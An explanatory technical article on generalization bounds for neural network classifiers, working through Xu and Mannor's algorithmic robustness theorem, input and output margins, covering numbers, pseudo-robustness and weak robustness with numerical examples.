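# Classification margin and algorithmic robustness in generalization bounds for neural network classifiers

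## Generalization, decision boundaries and two kinds of margin

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "truck". A learning algorithm builds this function from labelled examples, and people then use it on new inputs. A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far the classifier's error rate on new data can exceed its error rate on the examples. Many bounds depend on how flexible the learning method is. The bounds here depend on geometry, specifically how far the examples lie from the places where the prediction changes and how many small regions it takes to cover the input space.

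### Training error, expected error and the gap

A sample is an input x together with its correct label y. The input is a list of d numbers, called features. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A training set has n samples. The theory assumes that these are drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution, and that new data will come from the same distribution. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but say that the puzzle of why neural networks generalize does not depend on it.

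The 0-1 loss on a sample is 0 if the prediction matches the label and 1 if it does not. Its average over the training set is the training error. Its average over the whole distribution is the expected error, the probability of a mistake on a fresh sample. Because the distribution is unknown, the expected error has to be estimated, in practice on a test set not used in training. The generalization gap is the expected error minus the training error. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) uses "generalization error" for the absolute value of this gap, while *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses it for the expected error itself.

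A classifier can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A function that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is wrong on about 90 percent of both training images and new ones, so its gap is close to zero.

The training set is drawn at random, and an unlucky draw could consist almost entirely of cats. A generalization bound therefore limits the gap only with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, where δ is the failure probability. With δ = 0.01, the chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails is at most 1 percent.

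Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, gives such a guarantee for a classifier chosen before anyone has seen the data. It bounds the gap by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) in either direction, which is about 0.7 percentage points for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. But a learned classifier depends on the same samples used to measure its training error, so the inequality does not apply to it. Generalization theory is largely about handling this dependence.

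### Why a perfect fit guarantees little

For any finite training set, countless classifiers have zero training error. One is a lookup table that returns the stored label for each training image and "truck" for everything else. It misclassifies roughly nine in ten new images.

Neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) compares the same networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100 percent training accuracy in both cases. Without data augmentation or weight decay, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting, its test accuracy was 85.75 percent after training on true labels and 9.78 percent, or chance level, after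 training on random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore rose from about 14 percentage points to about 90, while the architecture, the parameter count and the number of training images, n, stayed the same. A bound that holds for every distribution and depends only on those three things must cover both runs, so it cannot guarantee a gap smaller than about 90 points even for the network trained on true labels, which makes it practically vacuous.

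In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels, each from different random starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets. Fit to the training set therefore does not by itself determine how a network behaves between training samples, and a useful bound needs another quantity that can differ between networks trained on true and random labels. One candidate is the distance from the training samples to the decision boundary.

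### The decision boundary and the two margins

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. The two highest scores tie at these inputs, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) uses this tie to define the boundary between two classes. With d features, the boundary is typically a surface of dimension d − 1, such as a curve in the plane when d = 2.

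*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines the input margin of a sample as the Euclidean distance from its input to the nearest input that gets a different prediction, whether or not the sample is classified correctly. Sokolić and colleagues instead use the radius of the largest ball around the input in which every point gets the correct label. The two definitions agree on correctly classified samples. A misclassified sample has no such ball, though it may be far from the boundary by the first definition. A classifier has margin γ on a training set if every training sample has an input margin of at least γ, so a single sample close to the boundary makes γ small.

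*Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) defines the output margin as the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when another class has a higher score.

A one-dimensional example shows that rescaling the scores can change the output margin without changing the input margin. The input is a single number x between 0 and 1. Class A has the score f(x) = 2x − 1, and class B has the constant score 0. The scores tie only at x = 0.5, so that point is the decision boundary. A sample of class A at x = 0.8 has output margin 0.6 and input margin 0.3. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes the score for A to 200x − 100 and leaves the score for B at 0, so the tie is still at x = 0.5. The predictions and the input margin stay the same, but the output margin rises to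 60.

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights, the input margin equals |f(x)| divided by the length of w (Guo and Zhang, 2021, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*). In the example, this is 0.6/2 before rescaling and 60/200 after it, both equal to 0.3. An output margin therefore means little until one divides it by some measure of how steeply the scores rise. Rescaling has a similar effect inside a network. Mouton describes how multiplying the weights of one layer by a large constant and dividing by the same constant at the next layer stretches distances at the layer in between without changing any prediction.

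Output margins are much easier to measure than input margins because they can be computed directly from the network's scores. Measuring an input margin requires finding the nearest point where the prediction changes, and Mouton reports that doing this exactly is considered intractable for deep networks. Researchers usually approximate the margin instead, or use algorithms that search for a small perturbation that changes the prediction. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the true margin. Papers use "margin" for either quantity, and also for distances measured at a network's inner layers, so it helps to check which one a given theorem or experiment is about.

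### Covering numbers, Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

The covering number N(ρ) is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ that together cover the set of possible inputs. In the earlier example, where that set is the interval from 0 to 1, a ball is an interval of length 2ρ. Since m balls cover a total length of at most 2ρm, it takes at least 1/(2ρ) balls to cover the whole interval. Laying the balls end to end covers it with 1/(2ρ) balls, rounded up to a whole number, so this is N(ρ). For ρ = 0.1 it is 5, with balls centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and for ρ = 0.05 it is 10.

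Halving the radius doubles the count on a line and multiplies it by about four in a square and about eight in a cube. In general, it multiplies the count by about 2ᵏ, where k is the intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. This k can be far smaller than the number of features d. For example, photographs of one cup on a turntable, taken with the camera and lighting fixed, might each contain 3,072 numbers, but the turntable's angle determines all of them, so k = 1.

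The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over the whole input space. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most Lr. The score 2x − 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and the rescaled score has one of 200. This is why von Berg and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant of the scores need not reflect the geometry of the boundary.

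A network's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the input features. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a small change in the input. Guo and Zhang describe the norm of the Jacobian as a local Lipschitz constant, and Sokolić and colleagues use this norm to lower-bound the input margin of a deep network.

### Two kinds of robustness, and stability

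Xu and Mannor (2010) introduced algorithmic robustness in *Robustness and Generalization*. The definition uses a partition of the space of labelled samples into K disjoint cells, fixed before any training data is seen. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the loss of the learned classifier on any possible sample differs by at most ε from its loss on any training sample in the same cell. The condition does not restrict the classifier in cells that contain no training samples. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) states that robustness in this sense is a deterministic property. Chance comes in later, through the number of samples that land in each cell.

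A classifier is adversarially robust at an individual input, for perturbations up to size r, if no such perturbation changes its prediction. This is equivalent to the input margin at that point being larger than r. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

An algorithm can be algorithmically robust even if its classifiers are very sensitive to small perturbations of the input. Suppose an algorithm separates two classes of numbers between 0 and 1 with a threshold that it can place only at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. These points divide the range into five intervals, and splitting each interval by label gives K = 10 cells. Whatever threshold the algorithm picks, the prediction is constant on each interval, so the loss is constant on each cell and the algorithm is (10, 0)-robust. But if the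 threshold is 0.4, the predicted class of an input at 0.399 changes when the input moves by about 0.001. Guo and Zhang's survey treats the two notions as the same, using "algorithmic robustness" as another name for resistance to perturbations smaller than the margin. A large margin at the training samples does imply algorithmic robustness for sufficiently small cells, but the threshold example shows that the converse is false.

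Algorithmic stability, by contrast, concerns changes to the training set. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's strongest version, uniform stability β, removing any one sample from any training set changes the loss at any point by at most β. Replacing a sample amounts to one removal and one addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved in *Train faster, generalize better* that if replacing one sample changes the expected loss at any point by at most ε, then the generalization gap, averaged over training sets and the algorithm's random choices, is at most ε in size. They applied the result to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks by many small adjustments of the weights. As Xu and Mannor explain, stability compares the prediction rules learned from two nearly identical training sets, whereas robustness compares the performance of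 one rule on two nearby samples.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training sample, can be robust without being uniformly stable. If training samples with different labels are always at least 2γ apart, any input closer than γ to a training sample is more than γ from every sample with a different label. The input therefore gets that training sample's label, and the rule has margin γ. With small enough cells, this gives ε = 0. The rule is not uniformly stable because removing a lone cat from among the dogs can change the prediction at that spot from right to wrong, which changes the 0-1 loss by 1 however large n is. The average effect is small, since a given sample is the nearest one for only about one new input in n, and Bousquet and Elisseeff count nearest-neighbour rules as very stable by a weaker, averaged measure.

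Zhang and colleagues also object that uniform stability is a property of the algorithm alone and does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. The margin γ can differ between the two networks because it is a property of the trained classifier.

### The argument in outline

Suppose a classifier has margin γ on its n training samples, and we divide the input space into pieces no wider than γ, then split each piece by label to get K cells. A new sample that falls into the same cell as a training sample has the same label and lies within γ of it. No decision boundary separates them, so they get the same prediction and the same loss, and ε = 0. If n is large compared with K, the share of training samples in each cell is also close to the probability that a new sample falls there. The expected error is then close to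 the training error, and Xu and Mannor's theorem bounds the gap between them by a term that shrinks roughly like √(K/n).

This argument doesn't use the network's depth or number of parameters, but it does depend on the number of cells, K. For inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1, with two classes and γ = 0.2, ten cells are enough. For images, K depends on the intrinsic dimension, k, and Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* that covering numbers can be exponential in the dimension. At k = 20, halving the margin multiplies the number of cells by about a million.

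## The algorithmic robustness theorem

The argument above assumes that the loss barely varies within each cell and that the training samples fall into the cells in roughly the right proportions. Xu and Mannor turned the first condition into a definition and proved that the second holds with high probability for any distribution, provided n is large compared with K. The proof is about a page long and uses little more than Hoeffding's inequality.

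### What makes an algorithm robust

Let s = (s₁, …, sₙ) be the training set and h the classifier that the algorithm learns from it. Write ℓ(h, z) for the loss of h on a labelled sample z, and suppose that this loss always lies between 0 and M. For the 0-1 loss, M = 1. With the K cells fixed, Xu and Mannor's condition for (K, ε)-robustness is that, for every training set s, every training sample sⱼ and every possible sample z in the same cell as sⱼ,

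|ℓ(h, sⱼ) − ℓ(h, z)| ≤ ε(s).

The cells must be the same for every training set, but ε(s) can vary, so an algorithm can be more robust on some training sets than on others.

Majority voting is a simple example of a robust algorithm. It divides the input space into m regions and gives each region the majority label of its training samples. The prediction is constant on each region, so with two classes, splitting each region by label gives K = 2m cells on which the loss is constant. The algorithm is therefore (2m, 0)-robust, even if the training labels are random.

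More often the loss varies a little within a cell. If the loss is c-Lipschitz in the input, then cells of width w give ε = cw. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K, and the theorem's bound grows with both.

### The theorem

Suppose that an algorithm is (K, ε)-robust and that the n training samples are independent draws from one distribution. Then for any δ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected error − training error| ≤ ε(s) + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

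For a general loss, "error" here means average loss. The threshold rule from the previous section was (10, 0)-robust. With δ = 0.01, the theorem limits its gap to 15.2 percentage points for n = 1,000 and 2.1 points for n = 50,000. For the 0-1 loss, the bound becomes vacuous once K reaches about 0.72n, because the second term is then at least 1. With 50,000 training images, this happens if making ε small takes more than about 36,000 cells.

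### Splitting the gap

Let pᵢ be the probability that a new sample lands in cell i, nᵢ the number of training samples in that cell, and aᵢ the average loss of h on new samples that land there. The expected error is Σ pᵢaᵢ. The proof compares it with Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ, which keeps the same averages but weights them by the training set's proportions. By the triangle inequality, the gap is at most

|Σ (nᵢ/n)aᵢ − training error| + |Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ/n)aᵢ|.

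The term on the left measures how much the loss varies within cells. Each training sample's loss differs by at most ε from every other loss in its cell, and therefore from their average aᵢ. The average difference over the n training samples is then also at most ε. Empty cells have nᵢ = 0 and add nothing to the term, so the definition can ignore them.

The term on the right measures the mismatch between cell frequencies and cell probabilities. Every aᵢ lies between 0 and M, so this term is at most M Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n|. An empty cell with probability pᵢ still adds pᵢ to the sum, as if the classifier had the worst possible loss everywhere in that cell.

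This step also handles the classifier's dependence on the data. The averages aᵢ depend on the training set through h, possibly in a very complicated way, but the bound allows for any values between 0 and M. The remaining expression involves only the counts and probabilities of the cells, which the training procedure cannot influence.

The second term therefore applies to every classifier at once, regardless of how it was chosen. The same steps show that the expected loss of any classifier is at most this term plus the average, over the training samples, of the worst loss in each sample's cell. Xu and Mannor suggest training a classifier by minimizing that average. Adversarial training, which fits a network to the worst small perturbations of its training inputs, has the same form but uses a ball around each sample instead of its cell.

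### Where the factor 2ᴷ comes from

The remaining step is to bound the total mismatch, Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n|. By the Bretagnolle-Huber-Carol inequality, the probability that it reaches λ is at most 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2). Xu and Mannor take the inequality from a textbook. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2021), a paper on voting power, gives a short proof in its appendix.

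Suppose four cells each have probability 0.25, and 100 training samples fall into them as 30, 27, 22 and 21. The deviations are +5, +2, −3 and −4 percentage points, so the total mismatch is 14 points. The two overfull cells together hold 57 samples instead of the expected 50, an excess of 7 points, or half the total mismatch. In general, frequencies and probabilities both add up to 1, so excesses and shortfalls cancel, and the total mismatch is exactly twice the largest excess over any set of cells.

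For a set of cells fixed in advance, the fraction of training samples that land in it is an average of n independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, this fraction exceeds its expected value by λ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nλ²/2). Which cells are overfull depends on the sample, so the proof has to cover every set of cells. K cells have 2ᴷ subsets, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one has such an excess is at most 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem, where the K ln 2 term is the logarithm of 2ᴷ.

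The theorem's constants can be tightened. The empty set and the set of all cells can never have an excess, so counting 2ᴷ − 2 sets is enough. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, credit this refinement to Weissman and colleagues. The cancellation just described gives a larger improvement. Because the deviations sum to zero, |Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ/n)aᵢ| is at most M times the largest excess, and so at most half of M Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n|. This halves the theorem's second term, which reduces the threshold rule's 15.2 points to 7.6. An identity in Qian and colleagues' paper is equivalent.

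The total mismatch can, however, grow with √K. Qian and colleagues' result for K equally likely cells implies that, in the limit of large n, the average total mismatch is about √(2(K − 1)/(πn)), roughly two thirds of the inequality's main term, √(2K ln 2/n). They were responding to a 2017 lemma by Agrawal and Jia that did not depend on K. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that Agrawal and Jia accepted the refutation. Equally likely cells are a bad case, and Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound is tighter on many distributions because it counts only occupied cells.

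The factor 2ᴷ appears because the robustness theorem uses no information about which patterns of error an algorithm can produce. When ε = 0, the classifier is either right throughout an occupied cell or wrong throughout it, and the proof allows for every such pattern. The threshold rule has ten cells and hence 1,024 sets of cells, but it can produce only four classifiers. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to those four gives a bound of 5.8 points at n = 1,000, which is better than even the halved version. Allowing for every pattern makes the theorem general but loose for simple algorithms.

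The proof uses the training data only through the cell counts, so the theorem extends easily to other settings. Xu and Mannor prove versions for quantiles of the loss, such as the median, and for samples from a Markov chain, where each sample may depend on the one before. Their printed proof for Markov chains loses a factor of 2 in the mismatch, but the stated bound still holds because of the slack just described. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends the theorem to samples whose dependencies form a graph. If new data come from a different distribution than the training data, the bound gains another term, the total difference between the two distributions' cell probabilities.

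### Why the cells must come before the data

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to sets of cells fixed before the samples are drawn. If the cells may depend on the samples, the theorem is false.

The theorem would be false if the cells could be chosen after training. For any algorithm, one cell could then hold every labelled sample that h classifies correctly, and another could hold every sample that it gets wrong. The 0-1 loss is 0 throughout the first cell and 1 throughout the second, so K = 2 and ε = 0. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem would limit the gap of every algorithm to about 1.5 percentage points, but the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels has a gap of about 90 points.

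The proof breaks down at the mismatch term. That network classifies all 50,000 training images correctly, so the "wrong" cell contains no training samples, although about 90 percent of new samples fall into it. The total mismatch is about 1.8 out of a possible 2. Such a large deviation would be extremely unlikely for a cell fixed in advance, but training changed this cell until it contained no training samples.

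The cells must be fixed "in advance" only in the sense that they cannot depend on the n training samples that the proof counts. They can be designed using a separate batch of data, for example. Majhi, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEX*, apply the theorem to a method that turns topological summaries of data into feature vectors. Their partition does not depend on the training set, and the resulting bound is numerically vacuous.

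Some algorithms have no natural fixed partition. The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels an input by a vote among its k closest training samples, so the regions where its prediction is constant depend on the training set. Xu and Mannor left open whether a meaningful bound holds when the partition can depend on the data, and noted that their proof does not extend straightforwardly to this case.

### Choosing the number of cells after training

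Fixing K in advance is inconvenient because the best K usually depends on the trained classifier. For a large-margin classifier, for example, ε drops to 0 once the cells are no wider than the margin, but the margin is unknown before training.

Xu and Mannor's solution is to fix a whole list of partitions beforehand, one for each K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that the algorithm is (K, ε_K)-robust for every K on the list. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds for all K simultaneously:

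gap ≤ ε_K(s) + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(K(K + 1)/δ)) / n).

One can therefore choose the K that minimizes the right-hand side after seeing the trained classifier. The proof applies the original theorem to each partition with failure probability δ/(K(K + 1)) in place of δ. This equals δ/K − δ/(K + 1), so everything except the initial δ cancels in the sum over all K, and the total failure probability is at most δ.

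Letting K depend on the training set adds 2 ln(K(K + 1)) under the square root, which has a small effect. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term rises from 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points at K = 10, and from 16.7 to 16.9 points at K = 1,000. If ε_K is the same for every training set, the added logarithm is unnecessary because the best K is known before training.

A numerical example shows the trade-off. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, there are two classes, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. Cutting the interval into K/2 equal pieces and splitting each by label gives K cells of width 2/K, so ε_K = 2/K. With the same n and δ, the bound on the gap is as follows.

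| Number of cells, K | Variation within cells, ε_K | Mismatch term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
| 90 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.169 | 0.171 |

The best K is close to 90. The corollary allows K to be chosen after training, but the single partition for each K must be fixed before the data arrive. The partition into the two cells "classified correctly" and "classified wrongly" therefore does not qualify unless the classifier was chosen without looking at the data.

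### How a single cell can spoil the bound

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, point out that a single cell can make ε useless. For the 0-1 loss, the smallest possible ε is either 0 or 1. It is 1 if any cell contains both a correctly classified training sample and a possible sample that the classifier gets wrong. The bound is then vacuous, even if the classifier is excellent everywhere else.

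They also argue that when classes overlap, as with a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, even the best possible classifier has ε = 1 under every finite partition. This claim is too strong. The best possible classifier depends only on the distribution, so the labeled examples it classifies correctly and those it classifies wrongly form two valid cells, fixed before any data is drawn, and ε = 0 on both. In practice, however, nobody knows these cells. If the cells are instead small balls split by label, the objection holds wherever the decision boundary crosses an occupied cell.

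Xu and Mannor's own remedy is pseudo-robustness, which requires the condition for only n̂ of the n training samples. The bound on the gap becomes

(n̂/n) ε(s) + M ((n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)).

The proof is the same, except that each of the n − n̂ exceptional samples may differ from its cell's average by up to M. If 2 percent of the training samples lie in cells where the classifier is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the bound grows by 2 percentage points, whereas under the original definition ε would be 1.

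Than and colleagues instead give each occupied cell its own ε and average these values, weighting each by its cell's share of the training samples. Under the 0-1 loss, this average equals the share of training samples in mixed cells, which is also the penalty for pseudo-robustness. Their version differs more for losses that take many values. It also refers only to the trained classifier and makes no assumption about what the algorithm would do on other training sets. Xu and Mannor's proof does not need that assumption either, because it uses the robustness condition only for the given training set.

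### Weak robustness

These examples suggest that an algorithm can generalize well without being usefully robust. Xu and Mannor therefore looked for a weaker property shared by all algorithms that generalize.

Fix an infinite sequence of training samples, and train on the first n of them for larger and larger n. The algorithm generalizes along this sequence if the gap tends to 0. To define weak robustness, consider test sets of n samples each, and for each n choose a collection Dₙ of such test sets. The algorithm is weakly robust along the sequence if one can choose these collections so that

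- a fresh random test set belongs to Dₙ with probability tending to 1, and
- the largest difference between the training error and the average loss on any test set in Dₙ tends to 0.

Xu and Mannor proved that an algorithm generalizes along a sequence if and only if it is weakly robust along it.

One direction has a short proof. The expected error equals the expected average loss on n fresh samples. Suppose that a fresh test set belongs to Dₙ with probability at least 1 − δ, and that every test set in Dₙ has an average loss within η of the training error. The remaining test sets have total probability at most δ, and their average loss differs from the training error by at most M. The gap between the expected error and the training error is therefore at most η + δM, and both terms tend to 0.

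Xu and Mannor prove the other direction by contradiction, but one can also construct a suitable Dₙ directly. Suppose the gap tends to 0. Let Dₙ contain every test set whose average loss differs from the training error by at most the gap plus M/n^(1/4). This bound tends to 0, as the definition requires. The classifier does not depend on the fresh test samples, so by Hoeffding's inequality, its average loss on them differs from the expected error by more than M/n^(1/4) with probability at most 2 exp(−2√n). A fresh test set therefore belongs to Dₙ with probability tending to 1.

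### How much geometry the equivalence contains

Xu and Mannor conclude that robustness is a fundamental property that learning algorithms need in order to work. Their proof does not show that every algorithm that generalizes must treat nearby inputs alike, which would be a striking result about margins.

Xu and Mannor describe a test set in Dₙ as something like a perturbed copy of the training set. This description fits when the algorithm is robust in the original sense, with a finite K for every ε > 0. Dₙ can then consist of the test sets that fall into the cells in nearly the same proportions as the training set, so that the samples of the two sets nearly pair off cell by cell. But weak robustness is defined by comparing average losses, without reference to cells or distances, and the Dₙ used to prove its equivalence to generalization consists of the test sets on which the classifier does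 about as well as it did in training. Weak robustness therefore means that the average loss on n fresh samples is close to the training error with high probability. By the law of large numbers, that average is also close to the expected error, so the equivalence is correct but comes close to restating what generalization means.

An artificial classifier shows how much the two ideas can differ. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always A. The algorithm ignores its training set and always returns the same classifier, which predicts B when the fourth decimal digit of the input is 7 and A otherwise. The classifier is wrong on 10 percent of new inputs, and its training error tends to 10 percent as the training set grows, so the algorithm generalizes and is weakly robust. Yet every input lies within 0.001 of the decision boundary, and every interval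 of width 0.001 contains both right and wrong predictions.

The same algorithm is also (2, 0)-robust under Xu and Mannor's original definition, because the cells "fourth digit is 7" and "fourth digit is not 7" are fixed before the data are seen and the loss is constant on each. Their definition allows cells of any shape, so it places no geometric condition on the cells either. Geometry matters only when one builds the cells from small balls and counts how many are needed to cover the input space.

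*Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (Bellet, 2012) extends both the theorem and the equivalence to metric learning, where an algorithm learns a distance function from pairs of examples. The equivalence still holds there because its proof only needs averages that converge. For the same reason, the equivalence gives no convergence rate. Xu and Mannor note that the gap may shrink at different speeds for different distributions, so weak robustness by itself gives no bound for any particular n.

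## From a margin to a bound on test error

Xu and Mannor's theorem holds for cells of any shape. Given an input margin, we can therefore make the cells small enough that no cell contains both a training sample and a point where the classifier predicts a different class. The number of cells then depends only on the margin, the number of classes and the size of the input space.

### Building the cells

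Suppose N(γ/2) balls of radius γ/2 cover the set of possible inputs. The balls overlap, but the theorem needs disjoint cells, so Xu and Mannor take the balls in order and make each cell the part of its ball that no earlier ball covers. Two points in the same cell lie within γ/2 of the centre of its ball, so by the triangle inequality they are at most γ apart. Splitting every cell by label gives K = (number of classes) · N(γ/2) cells.

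If every training sample has an input margin above γ, any possible sample in a training sample's cell shares both its label and its prediction, as in the outline given earlier. The 0-1 loss is then constant on every cell that holds a training sample, so ε = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n), where K = (number of classes) · N(γ/2).

The margin has to be strictly greater than γ. Xu and Mannor's first version of the result requires only that the prediction stay constant at distances less than γ from a training sample, but their cells can contain two points exactly γ apart. For example, suppose γ = 0.2, a training sample is at 0, and the prediction changes at 0.2. If the first cell is the closed interval [0, 0.2], the loss is not constant on it. Their later version fixes this by requiring a margin greater than γ.

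The proof works for any distance, provided the margin and the covering number use the same one. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, state the result for two classes and a family of distances that includes Euclidean distance and the largest change in any single feature.

### A two-dimensional example

Let the inputs be points in the unit square, with two classes, n = 10,000 training samples, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. One class might lie where the first coordinate is below 0.3 and the other where it is above 0.7, with the decision boundary at 0.5.

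A square grid is easier to handle than discs. It works equally well, because the proof only needs cells of diameter at most γ. The diameter of a small square is its diagonal. In a 7 × 7 grid the diagonal is √2/7 ≈ 0.202, slightly too long, and in an 8 × 8 grid it is 0.177. The 8 × 8 grid has 64 squares, and splitting them by label gives K = 128. The bound on the gap is

√((2 · 128 · 0.693 + 2 · 2.996) / 10,000) ≈ 0.135,

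or 13.5 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the number of cells. Without the δ term it would still be 13.3 points.

A better partition would lower the bound somewhat. No set of diameter 0.2 has a larger area than a disc of radius 0.1, which covers about 0.0314 of the square, so every valid partition has at least 32 pieces. K is therefore at least 64, and the bound is at least 9.7 points. The halved constant from the previous section reduces the grid's bound from 13.5 points to 6.8. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, so with the original constant, a guarantee of one percentage point requires about 1.8 million samples. More classes raise the bound, which reaches 29.9 points for ten classes on the same grid.

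The bound also depends on the choice of distance. If the distance between two points is the larger of their two coordinate differences, squares with side 0.2 have diameter 0.2, and a 5 × 5 grid is enough. K falls to 50 and the bound to 8.7 points. But a margin of 0.2 in this distance is a stronger condition, because the prediction must be constant on a square of side 0.4 around each training sample, not only on the disc inside it.

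### Cells without training samples

Robustness doesn't restrict the classifier in cells without training samples, so the boundary can run through an empty square of the grid, and the classifier can misclassify everything in it. Splitting cells by label also makes some errors certain. If a square contains training samples of class A only, and the classifier labels them correctly, it predicts A throughout the square and misclassifies any new sample of class B that lands there.

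The effect of such errors on test error depends on how likely new samples are to land in empty cells. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) bounds the missing mass, which is the total probability of the outcomes that do not appear in a random sample. A cell of probability p stays empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. This product is largest when p is 1/(n + 1) and never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. With K cells, the expected missing mass is therefore at most K/(en), which is 0.47 percentage points in the example.

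With 10,000 samples and 128 equally likely cells, the probability left in unseen cells is practically zero. A distribution close to the worst case gives 127 cells a probability of about 1 in 10,000 each and the remaining cell all the rest. Much more probability can go unseen when cells outnumber samples, and with a million equally likely cells, 10,000 samples leave about 99 percent of it unseen.

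If the classifier labels every training sample correctly, the missing mass leads to a much better bound than the theorem. The loss is then 0 throughout every occupied cell, so all errors on new samples come from empty cells, and the expected error is at most the missing mass. For a fixed set of cells with total probability q, all n training samples miss the set with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). There are 2ᴷ sets of cells. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

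expected error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In the example, this bound is 0.92 percentage points, while the theorem's is 13.5. With both written as fractions, it is always half the square of the theorem's bound, so it shrinks like K/n rather than √(K/n). Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point therefore takes about 9,200 samples instead of 1.8 million. The theorem is much weaker here because it also covers classifiers that make mistakes in occupied cells. The training error of those classifiers depends on how many samples land in the cells with mistakes, and this count fluctuates by an amount of order √n.

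### Constant predictions and correct predictions

Whether this sharper bound applies depends on the definition of the margin. Xu and Mannor require the prediction to be constant near a training sample, and Sokolić and colleagues also require it to be correct. A classifier that meets both requirements at every training sample has zero training error, so its gap equals its expected error and the sharper bound applies.

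A classifier can satisfy Xu and Mannor's condition with any training error. The classifier mentioned earlier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has no decision boundary, so every training sample has an infinite margin. One piece covers the whole input space, and splitting it by label gives K = 10. With 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the gap between training and test error to 2.0 percentage points. A large margin in this sense makes the training error a reliable estimate of the test error, even when the training error is high, as it is here at about 90 percent.

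The weaker condition is useful when some training labels are wrong. Suppose that 2 percent of the samples in the two-dimensional example are mislabelled, and that the classifier assigns them the class of the surrounding samples. By Xu and Mannor's definition, the mislabelled samples can have margins as large as any others. The training error is 2 percent and the gap is at most 13.5 percentage points, so the expected error is at most 15.5 percent. By the definition of Sokolić and colleagues, the mislabelled samples violate the condition. One could treat them as exceptions, as described below, but they would then count twice, once in the training error and once as exceptions, and the bound would rise to 17.5 percent.

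Xu and Mannor's definition is lenient in another way, because it counts changes of prediction only at possible inputs. The decision boundary may pass very close to a photograph if no possible input lies just beyond it. The proof still works because it compares training samples only with possible samples. If the input space contains only images that cameras can produce, an adversarial example that no camera could produce does not reduce the margin, but one then has to find a covering number for that space.

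### Samples close to the boundary

Real training sets usually contain some samples close to the boundary, and pseudo-robustness allows for them as exceptions. If n̂ of the n training samples have an input margin above γ, the algorithm is pseudo-robust with ε = 0 and the same K, as Xu and Mannor show, and their bound becomes

gap ≤ (n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

If 200 of the 10,000 samples in the example are too close to the boundary, the bound is 0.020 + 0.135 = 0.155. The square-root term shrinks as the training set grows, but the added 0.020 shrinks only if the share of samples near the boundary does.

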